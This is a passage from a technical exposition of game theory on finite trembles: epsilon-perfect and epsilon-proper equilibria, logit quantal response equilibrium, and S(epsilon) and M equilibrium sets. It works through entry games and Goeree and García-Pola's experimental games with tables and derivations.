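Acquiescing only weakly dominates fighting in the original game, but strictly dominates it here. Staying out also strictly dominates entering. In the only equilibrium, the entrant intends to stay out and the incumbent intends to acquiesce. These intentions are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because an entrant who was certain that the incumbent would acquiesce would enter. A model with finite trembles can therefore predict intentions that no refinement of Nash equilibrium could select.

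Price wars can become more common as mistakes become less likely. When ε falls from just above 1/2 to just below it, the entrant goes from entering about a third of the time to about two-thirds. Price wars rise from about 11% of plays to about 22%, even though the incumbent is slightly less likely to make a mistake.

Using one ε for both firms also makes the model easier to refute. Incumbents should fight exactly as often as entrants stay out when ε is below 1/2, and exactly as often as entrants enter when it is above 1/2. If incumbents fought 10% of the time and entrants stayed out 30% of the time in a large sample, no value of ε would fit. A model with a separate ε for each firm would fit these figures.

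The firms do not need to know each other's error rates precisely. The incumbent acquiesces if it expects any positive chance of entry, and the entrant needs to know only whether the incumbent fights more or less than a third of the time. Goeree and García-Pola see this tolerance for inaccurate beliefs as an advantage over quantal response equilibrium, in which beliefs must match actual choices.

### How payoffs matter, and how they don't

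The value of ε at which the entrant changes its mind depends on its payoffs. If uncontested entry earns v instead of 3, the entrant enters when v/(1 + ε) is above 2, or equivalently when

ε < v/2 − 1

The entrant intends to enter at v = 2.2 only if ε is below 0.1, and at v = 4 for every ε below 1. Selten's limit predicts entry whenever v is above 2, whether the market is worth 2.01 or 200. With finite trembles, the gain from entering has to be large enough to outweigh the risk of an accidental price war.

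The incumbent's error rate, by contrast, does not depend on the stakes. If a price war cost the incumbent 1,000 instead of 1, it would still fight by mistake 40% of the time at ε = 2/3. This is implausible for a real firm, and it happens because the model gives all inferior options the same probability. Researchers can estimate a new ε for each game, but then they cannot use the model to predict how behaviour will change when the stakes do.

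The model gives two different predictions for fully rational players, depending on whether ε equals zero or approaches it. When ε = 0, players can choose any pure or mixed strategy, so every Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of the model, including (stay out, fight). For every positive ε, however small, the incumbent intends to acquiesce. As ε goes to zero, play approaches (enter, acquiesce), the only perfect equilibrium.

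In games with several perfect equilibria, the limit may include only some of them, because the model requires equal trembles, whereas Selten allowed any pattern. In Selten's horse, where every player has two options, equal trembles lead to the equilibrium in which player 3 plans to go right a quarter of the time. The game's other perfect equilibria require players 1 and 2 to make mistakes at different rates.

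### Other uses of the word epsilon

Game theorists use ε for several quantities, some with nearly identical names. Myerson's epsilon-perfect profiles are the closest to the model's equilibria. He required each inferior option to have probability at most ε, while the model fixes that probability at η. Since η is never above ε, every equilibrium of the model with ε above zero is one of Myerson's profiles for the same ε, but some of Myerson's profiles are not equilibria of the model. For example, the earlier profile in which the entrant enters with probability 0.95 and the incumbent acquiesces with probability 0.98 meets Myerson's condition for ε = 0.05. It is not an equilibrium of the model, which has a single ε, because the entrant's mistakes imply ε of about 0.053 and the incumbent's about 0.020.

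Myerson's condition was also meant for small ε. If a player has two options and ε = 0.6, the condition lets the player choose the worse one 60% of the time, whereas the model never makes an inferior option more likely than the best one.

ε can also mean the chance that a player makes an error at all, as in McDonald and Wagner's description of Selten's perturbed game. Suppose a player with three options chooses the best one with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model's ε is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the smallest ε that meets Myerson's condition is 0.1. If a player who errs picks uniformly at random from all three options, the chance of an error, McDonald and Wagner's ε, is 0.3.

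In other work, ε measures payoffs instead of probabilities. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The concept is useful when an analyst is unsure of the exact payoffs. If the true payoffs are within ε/2 of those in the model, every Nash equilibrium of the true game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the model.

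A strategy profile can be an equilibrium under one kind of epsilon and not under the other. (Stay out, fight) is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the entry game for any ε, because neither firm can gain by switching, but it is not an equilibrium of the epsilon-perfect model for any ε above zero. In the model's equilibrium at ε = 1/3, the incumbent loses 0.1875 on average through its mistakes and the entrant loses 0.0625, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium only for a tolerance of at least 0.1875. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would raise that tolerance to 1.875 and leave the model's ε at 1/3.

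The economist Roy Radner applied a payoff tolerance to games that last many periods. In a simplified version that Mailath and colleagues analyse, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Suppose they play 501 times, discount future payoffs by 1% per period, and plan to cooperate until somebody defects. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last period. The gain of 1 is worth only about 0.0066 at the start, so players who ignore losses of up to 0.01 can keep to the plan. Mailath and colleagues point out that the gain is worth 1 once the last period arrives. If players judge each choice when they make it, constant defection is the only possible outcome for any tolerance below 1.

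Radner's players cooperate deliberately because they would gain too little by defecting. In the epsilon-perfect model, players also cooperate with probability ε/(1 + ε) when the game lasts a single period, but only by mistake.

Some definitions contain both quantities. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) defines a "δ-almost ε-perfect equilibrium", in which players may choose an option with probability above ε only if its payoff is within δ of the best. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) likewise uses ε for the perturbation and δ for the approximation. Dilmé (2024) instead uses ε for the payoff loss and a separate "tremble" for the minimum probabilities.

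## How predictions change as epsilon falls from one to zero

As ε falls from 1 to 0 in the epsilon-perfect model, players make fewer mistakes, but their play does not always move closer to the Nash equilibrium. One example is the game Goeree and García-Pola call g1, which is simple enough to solve for every ε.

### The whole path in game g1

Game g1 looks the same from both players' positions. The table gives a player's own payoff:

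| | Opponent picks R | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| Y | 10 | 110 | 120 |

The only symmetric Nash equilibrium has both players choosing R. There are also asymmetric equilibria, such as one player choosing B and the other R, but subjects who meet a new opponent every round can hardly coordinate on one of those.

If the opponent picks R, B and Y with probabilities r, b and y, then B earns 230y − 20b more than R. So B is better than R when y/b is above 2/23 (about 0.087) and worse when it is below. Y is never the best option, because it beats B only if y/b is below 1/12 and beats R only if y/b is above 1/11.

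If both players intend to choose B, they play

(ε, 1, ε) / (1 + 2ε)

and y/b equals ε. B is therefore the best option, and this is an equilibrium, as long as ε is at least 2/23.

For smaller ε, the players cannot both intend B, because R would be better. They cannot both intend R either, because B and Y would then be equally likely mistakes, and B would be better. So they must be indifferent between R and B, which requires b = 11.5y. Y is inferior and has the minimum probability η = ε/(1 + 2ε), which gives

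(1 − 12.5η, 11.5η, η)

The two formulas agree at ε = 2/23, where both give (2/27, 23/27, 2/27). In the triangle of mixed strategies, the path runs straight from the centroid towards the B corner, turns sharply, and runs straight to the R corner.

| ε | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 2/23 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
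| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As ε falls from 1 to 2/23, players make fewer mistakes and choose R less often. They choose R more often than B only when ε is below 1/22, and R's share of choices reaches 90% only when ε is about 0.008.

Small trembles have such a large effect because all three options earn 10 against an opponent who picks R. A player's choice therefore depends entirely on what the opponent does the rest of the time. R is worth choosing only if the opponent picks B at least 11.5 times as often as Y. Equal trembles alone would make B and Y equally likely, so players have to choose B deliberately to reach that ratio. Each percentage point of minimum probability lowers the probability of R by 12.5 percentage points.

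With other payoffs, play can stay far from the Nash equilibrium even when mistakes are rarer. If B earns 2,010 against Y instead of 240, both players choosing R is still the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, but B is better than R whenever y/b is above 0.01. At ε = 0.01, players then choose B 98% of the time.

Players also need more precise beliefs in the second half of the path than in the first. In the first half, a player needs to know only that y/b is above 2/23, and a wide range of beliefs meet this condition. In the second half, players are willing to mix R and B only if they believe that y/b is exactly 2/23. Goeree and García-Pola count the model's tolerance for inaccurate beliefs in its favour, but this tolerance disappears in the half of the path that leads to the Nash equilibrium.

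### Equal trembles can lead to the worse equilibrium

Since the model's equilibria are equilibria of Selten's perturbed games, their limits as ε goes to zero are perfect equilibria. But the model requires equal trembles, which are not always the most sensible.

In Myerson's 3×3 game, each player has three options. If both choose their first option, (T, L), each gets 1. If both choose their second, (M, C), each gets 0. (T, L) is the only proper equilibrium, while (M, C) is perfect only if players make very harmful mistakes often enough. The first option is better than the second only if the opponent picks the first more than twice as often as the third. The third option is never best.

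If both players intend the second option, they pick the first and third equally often by mistake, so the second is better. This is true for every ε, so (ε, 1, ε)/(1 + 2ε) is always an equilibrium. The path that starts at the centroid follows this formula to (M, C).

If both players intend the first option, they pick it 1/ε times as often as the third, which is more than twice as often only if ε is below 1/2. A second branch, (1, ε, ε)/(1 + 2ε), therefore begins at ε = 1/2 and approaches (T, L) as ε falls to zero. It is not connected to the path from the centroid.

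Another branch also begins at ε = 1/2. On this branch, players are indifferent between their first two options and choose the three options with probabilities (2η, 1 − 3η, η). It too ends at (M, C). At ε = 0.01, the three equilibria are about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.97, 0.01).

The model does not determine which of these equilibria is played. Starting from random play and gradually reducing ε leads to an equilibrium in which each player gets 0 instead of 1. Myerson's objection to perfect equilibrium thus applies to the model too, since a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 7 remains as likely as one that barely lowers it.

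### Two models with rarer costly mistakes

The epsilon-proper model corrects this by ranking the mistakes, as in the proof that proper equilibria exist. Each option is ε times as likely as the one ranked just above it, so the corners of each player's confined set are the permutations of

(1, ε, ε², …, ε^(K−1)) · (1 − ε) / (1 − ε^K)

where K is the number of options. With three options there are six corners, one for each possible ranking, so the set is a hexagon instead of a small triangle. With two options, the epsilon-proper and epsilon-perfect models are identical. A player picks the point in the set with the highest expected payoff, and ties again allow any mixture of the corners that do equally well.

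Logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) makes the probability of a mistake depend on its exact cost. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took the idea from statistical models of individual choice. If option k has expected payoff uₖ, the player chooses it with probability

sₖ = exp(λuₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

The expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, which come from the same formula, so one has to solve for all the probabilities together. One justification for the formula is that players see each expected payoff with some random error added and choose the option that looks best. If the errors are independent across options and follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those the formula gives.

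ε runs from 1 to 0, while the logit parameter λ runs from 0 to infinity. Under logit, an option that earns d less than the best one is chosen exp(−λd) times as often, so λ measures sensitivity per unit of payoff, whereas ε is a pure ratio. Logit play is like a version of the epsilon-perfect model in which every inferior option has its own ε, set by its payoff shortfall d.

The table shows how a player with three options would choose under each model, given the options' expected payoffs:

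| Expected payoffs | Epsilon-perfect, ε = 0.5 | Epsilon-proper, ε = 0.5 | Logit, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 |
| 100, 99, 98 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |
| 1,000, 900, 500 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 100, 100, 50 | First two share 0.75 | First two share 0.86 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |

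The epsilon-perfect model depends only on which option is best, the epsilon-proper model depends on the full ranking of options, and the logit model depends on the sizes of the payoff differences between them.

In Myerson's game, both alternatives lead to (T, L). As λ grows, the probability of the low-payoff third option falls to zero while the first option stays about as likely as the second, so logit play cannot settle near (M, C). At λ = 1, players already choose their first option 66% of the time and their third less than 0.01% of the time.

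In the epsilon-proper model, the predictions change with a jump. Play is random at ε = 1. As ε starts to fall, players are most likely to choose their second option, then their first, then their third. Once ε is below 1/2, the first option is more than twice as likely as the third, which makes the first option the best. The first two options then swap places, and the probability of the first jumps from 29% to 57%.

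In g1, the jump is much larger. The equilibrium that starts at the centroid is (ε², 1, ε)/(1 + ε + ε²), because B earns the most, then Y, then R. It lasts until ε falls to 1/11, where players choose B 91% of the time. For smaller ε, R earns more than Y and so should be played more often, but Y would then be so rare that R would also earn more than B. In the only remaining symmetric equilibrium, players choose R about 91% of the time. A tiny change in ε therefore moves nearly all play from B to R, whereas play shifts gradually in the epsilon-perfect model.

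Logit also treats R and Y differently in g1. When players choose as the epsilon-perfect model predicts at ε = 0.2, picking R loses about 18.6 and picking Y loses 10, yet the model gives each a probability of 14%. Logit at λ = 0.063 gives R 7%, B 71% and Y 22%, which are the frequencies Goeree and García-Pola observed.

Their argument for the epsilon-perfect model as a theory is partly practical. Its equilibria satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities, so one can calculate the exact values of epsilon at which the predictions change, such as 2/23 in g1. Logit probabilities, by contrast, generally require a numerical solution.

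### Stakes and incentives

Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves both epsilon models' predictions unchanged, but it has the same effect on logit as multiplying λ by ten. It is unclear which response is more realistic. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments in which choices did not become less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred.

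For such cases they suggest a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce derived in 1959, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to a power of its expected payoff. The rule requires positive payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change its predictions, but adding a constant to them does.

Adding the same amount to both of a player's payoffs against a given choice by the opponent does not change the predictions of logit or either epsilon model, since the payoff differences and ranking stay the same. Goeree and Louis (2021), in *M Equilibrium*, tested this with five versions of a matching-pennies game that differed by such additions. Subjects' choices changed from version to version.

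The models disagree about what happens when one option becomes more attractive. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey use this game, in which X is a number above −1:

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks up | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row picks down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time whatever X is, because that makes the column player indifferent. The column player chooses Left with probability 2/(X + 3). Raising X therefore changes only the column player's behaviour, although X is the row player's payoff.

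Logit predicts that the row player plays Up more often as X rises. Goeree and colleagues report that people do the same in experiments with such games.

In the epsilon-perfect model, whether raising X changes how often the row player chooses up depends on ε. In the Nash equilibrium at X = 9, the column player chooses left a sixth of the time, which is possible with trembles if ε is at most 1/5. At X = 0, the figure is two-thirds, which is possible if ε is at most 1/2. So for any ε up to 1/5, the row player chooses up half the time at both X = 0 and X = 9. At ε = 0.3, raising X from 0 to 9 increases that figure from 50% to 77%. Small trembles cannot explain such an increase, because the players' deliberate randomising offsets them.

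### Logit can end at an imperfect equilibrium

As λ goes to infinity, logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game the path from random play leads to a single one. That equilibrium need not be perfect, as Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, which is a drawback of making error rates depend on payoffs.

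The entry game shows how this can happen. Suppose uncontested entry earns the entrant 2.2 instead of 3. Staying out still earns 2, and (enter, acquiesce) is still the only perfect equilibrium. Following the logit equations from random play gives:

| λ | Entrant enters | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

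If the entrant enters with probability p, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by p, so fighting is exp(−λp) times as likely as acquiescing. At first the incumbent plans to fight often enough to make entry unprofitable, so the entrant enters less often as λ grows. The probability of entry falls faster than λ rises, so λp goes to zero and fighting becomes as likely as acquiescing. In the limit, the entrant always stays out, and the incumbent plans to fight half the time even though fighting is weakly dominated.

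In the epsilon-perfect model, the incumbent responds fully to any difference in payoff, however small, so play approaches (enter, acquiesce) as epsilon falls to zero. Logit incumbents, which respond only weakly to small differences, may be more realistic here, since a real firm may not bother to correct a plan it expects to use once in 10,000 times.

Hou and colleagues describe a variant of logit QRE that always has a perfect limit. Players calculate their payoffs as if their opponents' strategies contained extra trembles. A number t falls from 1 to 0 and controls both the trembles and λ. The trembles shrink in proportion to t, while λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1 grows much faster.

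If the extra chance of entry is 1% at t = 1, for example, it is 0.1% at t = 0.1, where λ is about 8,100. At that λ, a 0.1% chance of entry makes fighting less than 0.0004 times as likely as acquiescing. In this variant, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely, as in logit, and no option ever becomes impossible, as Selten requires. The limit is perfect because λ grows fast enough for even the smallest trembles to affect choices.

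### Options that tie

Logit is one of many possible forms of QRE, and some of them are too flexible. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without restrictions on the random errors, QRE is consistent with any behaviour in any game. Suppose one option earns 1 and another earns 2. The error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and the better option has no error. The errors average zero, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

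Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rule out such cases by defining regular QRE, which places four conditions on how choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs:

- Every option has positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an option's payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely.
- An option with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Logit meets all four conditions, but the epsilon-perfect model with ε strictly between 0 and 1 meets only the first. Its probabilities jump when the best option changes and stay the same when an inferior option improves slightly but remains inferior. It also makes two inferior options equally likely even if one has a higher payoff.

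The second and fourth conditions together imply that options with equal payoffs are equally likely. The epsilon-perfect model allows their probabilities to differ, which can change which option is best. Goeree and Louis give a symmetric game in which R and B each earn a player 3 against R, 2 against B and 1 against Y, while Y earns 2, 3 and 4 against the same options. A player choosing between R and B gets the same payoffs from either, but an opponent who plays Y earns 2 against R and 3 against B.

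R earns r − b − 3y more than Y. In a regular QRE, r equals b, so Y is always the best and most likely choice. In the epsilon-perfect model, players may favour R over B for no reason, and if they do so strongly enough, Y is no longer best. At ε = 0.1, for every probability from 58% to 83%, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose R with that probability. The model can therefore describe a group that has settled on one of two identical options, but it predicts a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

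### Game g2

Goeree and García-Pola designed another symmetric game, g2, in which this freedom matters:

| | Opponent picks R | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Subjects chose B in 88% of 240 choices, and R and Y in 6% each. No regular QRE can produce a pattern like this. If B were the most likely choice, Y would earn more than R, so players would choose Y more often than R. But B earns 20(r − y) more than Y, which is negative when Y is more common than R. Y would then earn more than B and be chosen more often, which contradicts the assumption that B is most likely. B also always earns more than R, so the only possible order in a regular QRE, from most to least likely, is Y, B, R (apart from the limiting case of random play), and B's share can't reach one half.

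The epsilon-proper model fails in the same way. If B had the highest payoff and Y the second highest, Y would be more common than R, which would give Y a higher payoff than B. The model's only symmetric equilibrium is (ε², ε, 1)/(1 + ε + ε²), which converges to Y as ε falls to zero.

When players intend B, the epsilon-perfect model gives R and Y the same probability. B and Y then tie for best, and players can favour B, so (ε, 1, ε)/(1 + 2ε) is an equilibrium for every ε. Players intend Y in another equilibrium. Since B and Y already tie at the centroid, the path splits there into two straight lines, one to B and one to Y. Goeree and Louis found the same split in the 3×3 game that Blume and colleagues used to illustrate lexicographic beliefs. In that game, one line leads to a perfect equilibrium that is not proper.

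The equilibrium at B depends on players slipping to R and Y exactly equally often. If they slipped to Y slightly more often, Y would be strictly better than B and the equilibrium would disappear. This is awkward for Goeree and García-Pola, who criticise perfect equilibria that depend on one precise pattern of trembles. The more general version of their model, with a separate tremble for each option, avoids this problem because B is strictly best whenever slips to R are more common than slips to Y.

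Their own explanation relies on beliefs instead. They asked subjects how likely each choice was, and the average answer was 25% for R, 52% for B and 23% for Y. Against an opponent who plays this way, B earns 81.6 and Y earns 81.2. B is therefore the best reply to what subjects expected, although it only ties with Y against what they actually did. QRE rules out this explanation because it requires beliefs to match choices. But the payoff difference between B and Y is only 0.4, so a logit player with any moderate λ would choose them almost equally often. Explaining why subjects mostly chose B requires both inaccurate beliefs and a strong response to small payoff differences.

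## The sets of equilibria that finite trembles produce

The epsilon-perfect model has a single ε, so its predictions form a curve. In the entry game, that curve does not include the case where incumbents fight 10% of the time and entrants stay out 30% of the time. These rates are an equilibrium if every option has its own tremble, because entering still earns 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The same is true of any other pair of error rates where incumbents fight less than a third of the time and entrants stay out less than half the time, so the equilibria fill a rectangle.

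In game g1, separate trembles turn half of the curve into a region. R and Y no longer have to be equally likely mistakes, so any frequencies are an equilibrium if B is the most likely option and Y's probability is more than 2/23 of B's. These equilibria cover 27% of the triangle of mixed strategies and include the observed frequencies (7% R, 71% B and 22% Y).

Goeree and García-Pola describe such regions directly, without solving for the trembles behind each point, and use a single number to control their size.

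### Choices and beliefs that agree on the best option

An S(ε) equilibrium is a pair of sets. The choice set contains profiles σ of how often the players pick each option, and the belief set contains profiles ω of how often they expect each other to. For every σ and ω in the interiors of the two sets, and every option j of every player i,

uᵢⱼ(σ) < maxₖ uᵢₖ(σ) ⟺ uᵢⱼ(ω) < maxₖ uᵢₖ(ω) ⟹ σᵢⱼ < ε · maxₖ σᵢₖ

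Here uᵢⱼ(σ) is player i's expected payoff from option j if the others choose as in σ, and uᵢⱼ(ω) is the expected payoff if they choose as player i believes they will. The number ε lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The double arrow allows players to misjudge the choice frequencies, as long as the same options are best under their beliefs as under the actual frequencies. Goeree and García-Pola call such beliefs "consequentially unbiased". The single arrow requires players to choose each inferior option less than ε times as often as their most likely one. They may divide their choices in any way among options that tie for best.

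The two sets must also be as large as these conditions allow, and they include their boundaries. Since every σ in the interior must agree with every ω, all interior members of a set share the same best options.

Following Selten's approach, one could instead cap the probability of each inferior option at a fixed level, such as ε/K for a player with K options. With three options, that cap is always below 1/3, so a player who picks the best option 60% of the time and another 40% of the time violates the condition for every ε, despite favouring the best option. The ratio rule allows this behaviour once ε is above 2/3.

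### The entry game at two values of ε

Let f be the probability that the incumbent fights and x the probability that the entrant stays out. If there is any chance of entry, fighting is inferior, so f must be less than ε(1 − f), or equivalently

f < ε/(1 + ε)

At ε = 1/3, this makes f less than 1/4. The entrant does best by entering whenever f is below 1/3, so staying out is a mistake and x must also be less than 1/4. The choice set is a square with sides of 1/4, which covers 1/16 of all pairs (f, x).

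The belief set is much larger. The incumbent may hold any belief that leaves some chance of entry, and the entrant may hold any belief that puts the probability of a fight below 1/3. These combinations make up a third of all possible pairs of beliefs.

At ε = 2/3, f can be as high as 2/5, which allows two full-size choice sets:

| | Incumbent fights | Entrant stays out | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering is best | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/5 | 2/15 |
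| Staying out is best | 1/3 to 2/5 | 3/5 to 1 | 2/75 |

There are also two lower-dimensional sets. In one, the incumbent fights exactly a third of the time, so the entrant is indifferent and x can take any value. In the other, the entrant always stays out and the incumbent plans to fight at least a third of the time. The incumbent's two options then give it the same payoff, so f can take any value in that range. This set contains the empty threat that Selten's definition rules out.

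The second of these sets exists for every ε, including 1/3, so the conditions on choices and beliefs do not eliminate the threat. Goeree and García-Pola eliminate it with a separate rule that keeps only the choice sets with the most dimensions, which they call "robust". They argue that sets with fewer dimensions are irrelevant to actual behaviour, because random variation would almost never produce the exact frequencies those sets require.

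### A function that is zero on the choice sets

To check whether a profile belongs to a choice set, one can evaluate a single function, the S(ε) potential. For each player i, let Lᵢ be the list of options that the player picks at least ε times as often as their likeliest one. The potential is

Y(σ) = Σᵢ [ min(k in Lᵢ) uᵢₖ(σ) − maxₖ uᵢₖ(σ) ]

Each player contributes to the potential the lowest payoff on their list minus the highest payoff available. The potential is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if every listed option gives its player the highest available payoff. The choice sets consist of the potential's roots and some boundary points, which the definition adds separately.

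In the entry game at ε = 1/3, with f = 0.2 and x = 0.2, each firm picks its less common option a quarter as often as its more common one, so its list contains only the more common one. For the entrant this is entering, which earns 2.4 against 2 for staying out. For the incumbent it is acquiescing, which earns 1.2 against 0.4 for fighting. Each is the firm's best option, so Y = 0.

When x rises to 0.3, the entrant stays out 0.43 times as often as it enters. Staying out is then on its list, so the entrant contributes 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. The incumbent still contributes 0, so Y = −0.4 and the profile is not in any choice set. At ε = 2/3, staying out drops off the list again and Y returns to 0.

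At f = 1 and x = 1, the potential is zero for every ε because the entrant's only listed option earns 2 instead of 0, and fighting ties with acquiescing. The potential is therefore zero on the thin sets as well as the full-size ones.

### Why the sets contain the equilibria of Selten's perturbed games

Goeree and García-Pola state in their main theorem that the union of the choice sets for all ε between 0 and 1 equals the set of all epsilon-perfect equilibria. This holds for most profiles but needs a qualification.

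The proof starts by removing ε from the description of the choice sets. A profile is a root of the potential for some ε below 1 exactly when each player's most likely options are all best options. If they are, the ratio of each inferior option's probability to that of the player's most likely option is below 1. There are finitely many options, so we can choose an ε below 1 that exceeds all these ratios. If an inferior option is among the most likely, its ratio is 1 and no such ε exists.

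Next, we find trembles that turn such a profile into an equilibrium. We number a player's options from most to least likely, so that σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_K. We give every option except the first a tremble equal to its own probability, and the first a tremble of σ_K. This leaves a probability of σ₁ − σ_K, which the player can assign freely. The trembles differ by at most σ₂ − σ_K, which is no more than the remainder, so they meet the condition that no option is more likely than the intended one. Since option 1 is a best option, giving it the whole remainder is a best response, and the result is exactly σ. Doing this for every player produces an epsilon-perfect equilibrium.

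For the observed frequencies in g1, the trembles are 0.07 for R, 0.07 for B and 0.22 for Y, which leaves a probability of 0.64. B is the best option against these frequencies, so the player puts the remaining 0.64 on B and chooses it 71% of the time.

The converse starts from an epsilon-perfect equilibrium in which every player has a single best option. That option receives all the remaining probability, and the condition on trembles makes it at least as likely as any other. It is therefore the most likely option, and the profile belongs to a choice set, except in boundary cases where an inferior option is exactly as likely as the best one. This happens, for example, when trembles are so large that they force uniformly random play.

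Ties between best options can make this last step fail. Suppose a player's first two options always earn 1 and the third always earns 0, and that the trembles are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. These trembles are allowed because their largest difference, 0.3, is smaller than the remaining probability, 0.4. The player can split that remainder evenly between the two best options and play (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). This strategy is a best response, but no choice set contains it because the worst option is the most likely.

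The published proof misses this case because it assumes that a player's most likely option must be a best one. The theorem therefore holds only if ties and boundary cases are excluded. Ties cause no problem if all of a player's trembles are equal and sum to less than 1, as in the one-parameter model with ε below 1, because some best option is then always more likely than any inferior one.

The theorem makes it easier to calculate the whole set than to find an individual equilibrium, which requires solving for strategies that are best responses to each other within the smaller simplexes. To find the choice sets, one only has to check, for each possible pattern of best options, which profiles satisfy a finite list of polynomial inequalities.

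### How large the sets can be

Every game has an S(ε) equilibrium for every ε, because it has a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, every inferior option has probability zero, so the potential is zero, and correct beliefs support the choices. Raising ε only loosens the limit on inferior options, so each choice set lies inside some choice set for every larger ε.

A player's choices take up the most room when one option is best whatever the others do. Each of the K − 1 inferior options must then be less than ε times as likely as the best one. The share of the player's simplex that meets this condition is

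[ε/(1 + ε)] · [2ε/(1 + 2ε)] · … · [(K − 1)ε/(1 + (K − 1)ε)]

The formula comes from dividing the region according to how the inferior options rank in probability. With three options there are two rankings, each giving a small triangle. One triangle has corners (1, 0, 0), (1, ε, 0)/(1 + ε) and (1, ε, ε)/(1 + 2ε), and covers a share ε²/[(1 + ε)(1 + 2ε)] of the full triangle. Doubling this share gives the formula for K = 3. With K options, there are (K − 1)! pieces of equal size.

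| ε | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

In almost every game, no choice set can be larger than the product of these shares over all players, and the total size of all the sets cannot exceed the smallest share. In the entry game at ε = 2/3, the limits are 16% for one set and 40% for all of them. The two full-size sets together cover 16%. Belief sets have no such limit and can contain all possible beliefs if every player has a dominant option.

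A full-size set is guaranteed only for some ε. As a result, although choice sets always grow with ε, the predictions that survive the rule discarding thin sets may not. In the earlier version of matching pennies, where player 1 earns 2 if both pick heads, the only Nash equilibrium has player 1 picking heads half the time and player 2 a third of the time. For ε up to 1/2, this point is the only choice set, so the rule keeps it. At ε = 0.51, a full-size set appears in which player 1 picks heads at least 66% of the time and player 2 between 33.3% and 33.8% of the time. The rule then discards the Nash equilibrium and keeps this narrow set, which does not contain it.

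### Ranking every option instead of only the best

S(ε) equilibrium modifies M equilibrium, an earlier concept from Goeree and Louis that has no parameter. An M equilibrium is also a pair of choice and belief sets, but its conditions apply to the whole ranking of options. Players must be less likely to choose an option with a lower expected payoff than an option with a higher one, and their beliefs must rank all the options in the same order as actual choices do.

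Goeree and García-Pola object that this can make the choice sets too large. If one option pays $10 and the other nothing, M equilibrium predicts only that people will choose the $10 at least half the time, while S(ε) equilibrium at ε = 0.1 predicts at least 91% of the time.

The sets can also be too small, as in their symmetric game g3:

| | Opponent picks R | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks Y |
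|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose players pick R most often, then Y, then B. R then earns the most, but B earns more than Y even though players pick it less often. Every other strict ranking also leads to a contradiction, and the only symmetric M equilibrium is uniformly random play. S(ε) equilibrium is less demanding and allows the first ranking because R is both the best and the most likely choice. There are two similar sets, one where B is the favourite and one where Y is. Each of the three sets covers 1/12 of the triangle at ε = 1/2, and its share approaches 1/6 as ε approaches 1.

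M choice sets are closely related to two models from the previous section, regular QRE and Myerson's epsilon-proper profiles. Goeree and García-Pola say in one passage that these two models produce identical sets of predictions, but elsewhere they say only that the epsilon-proper set contains the regular QRE set. The proof by Goeree and Louis shows how both statements can be right.

Every regular QRE is epsilon-proper for some ε below 1. In a regular QRE, a worse option is always less likely than a better one, so the ratio of their probabilities is below 1. Since there are finitely many options, some ε below 1 is at least as large as all of these ratios.

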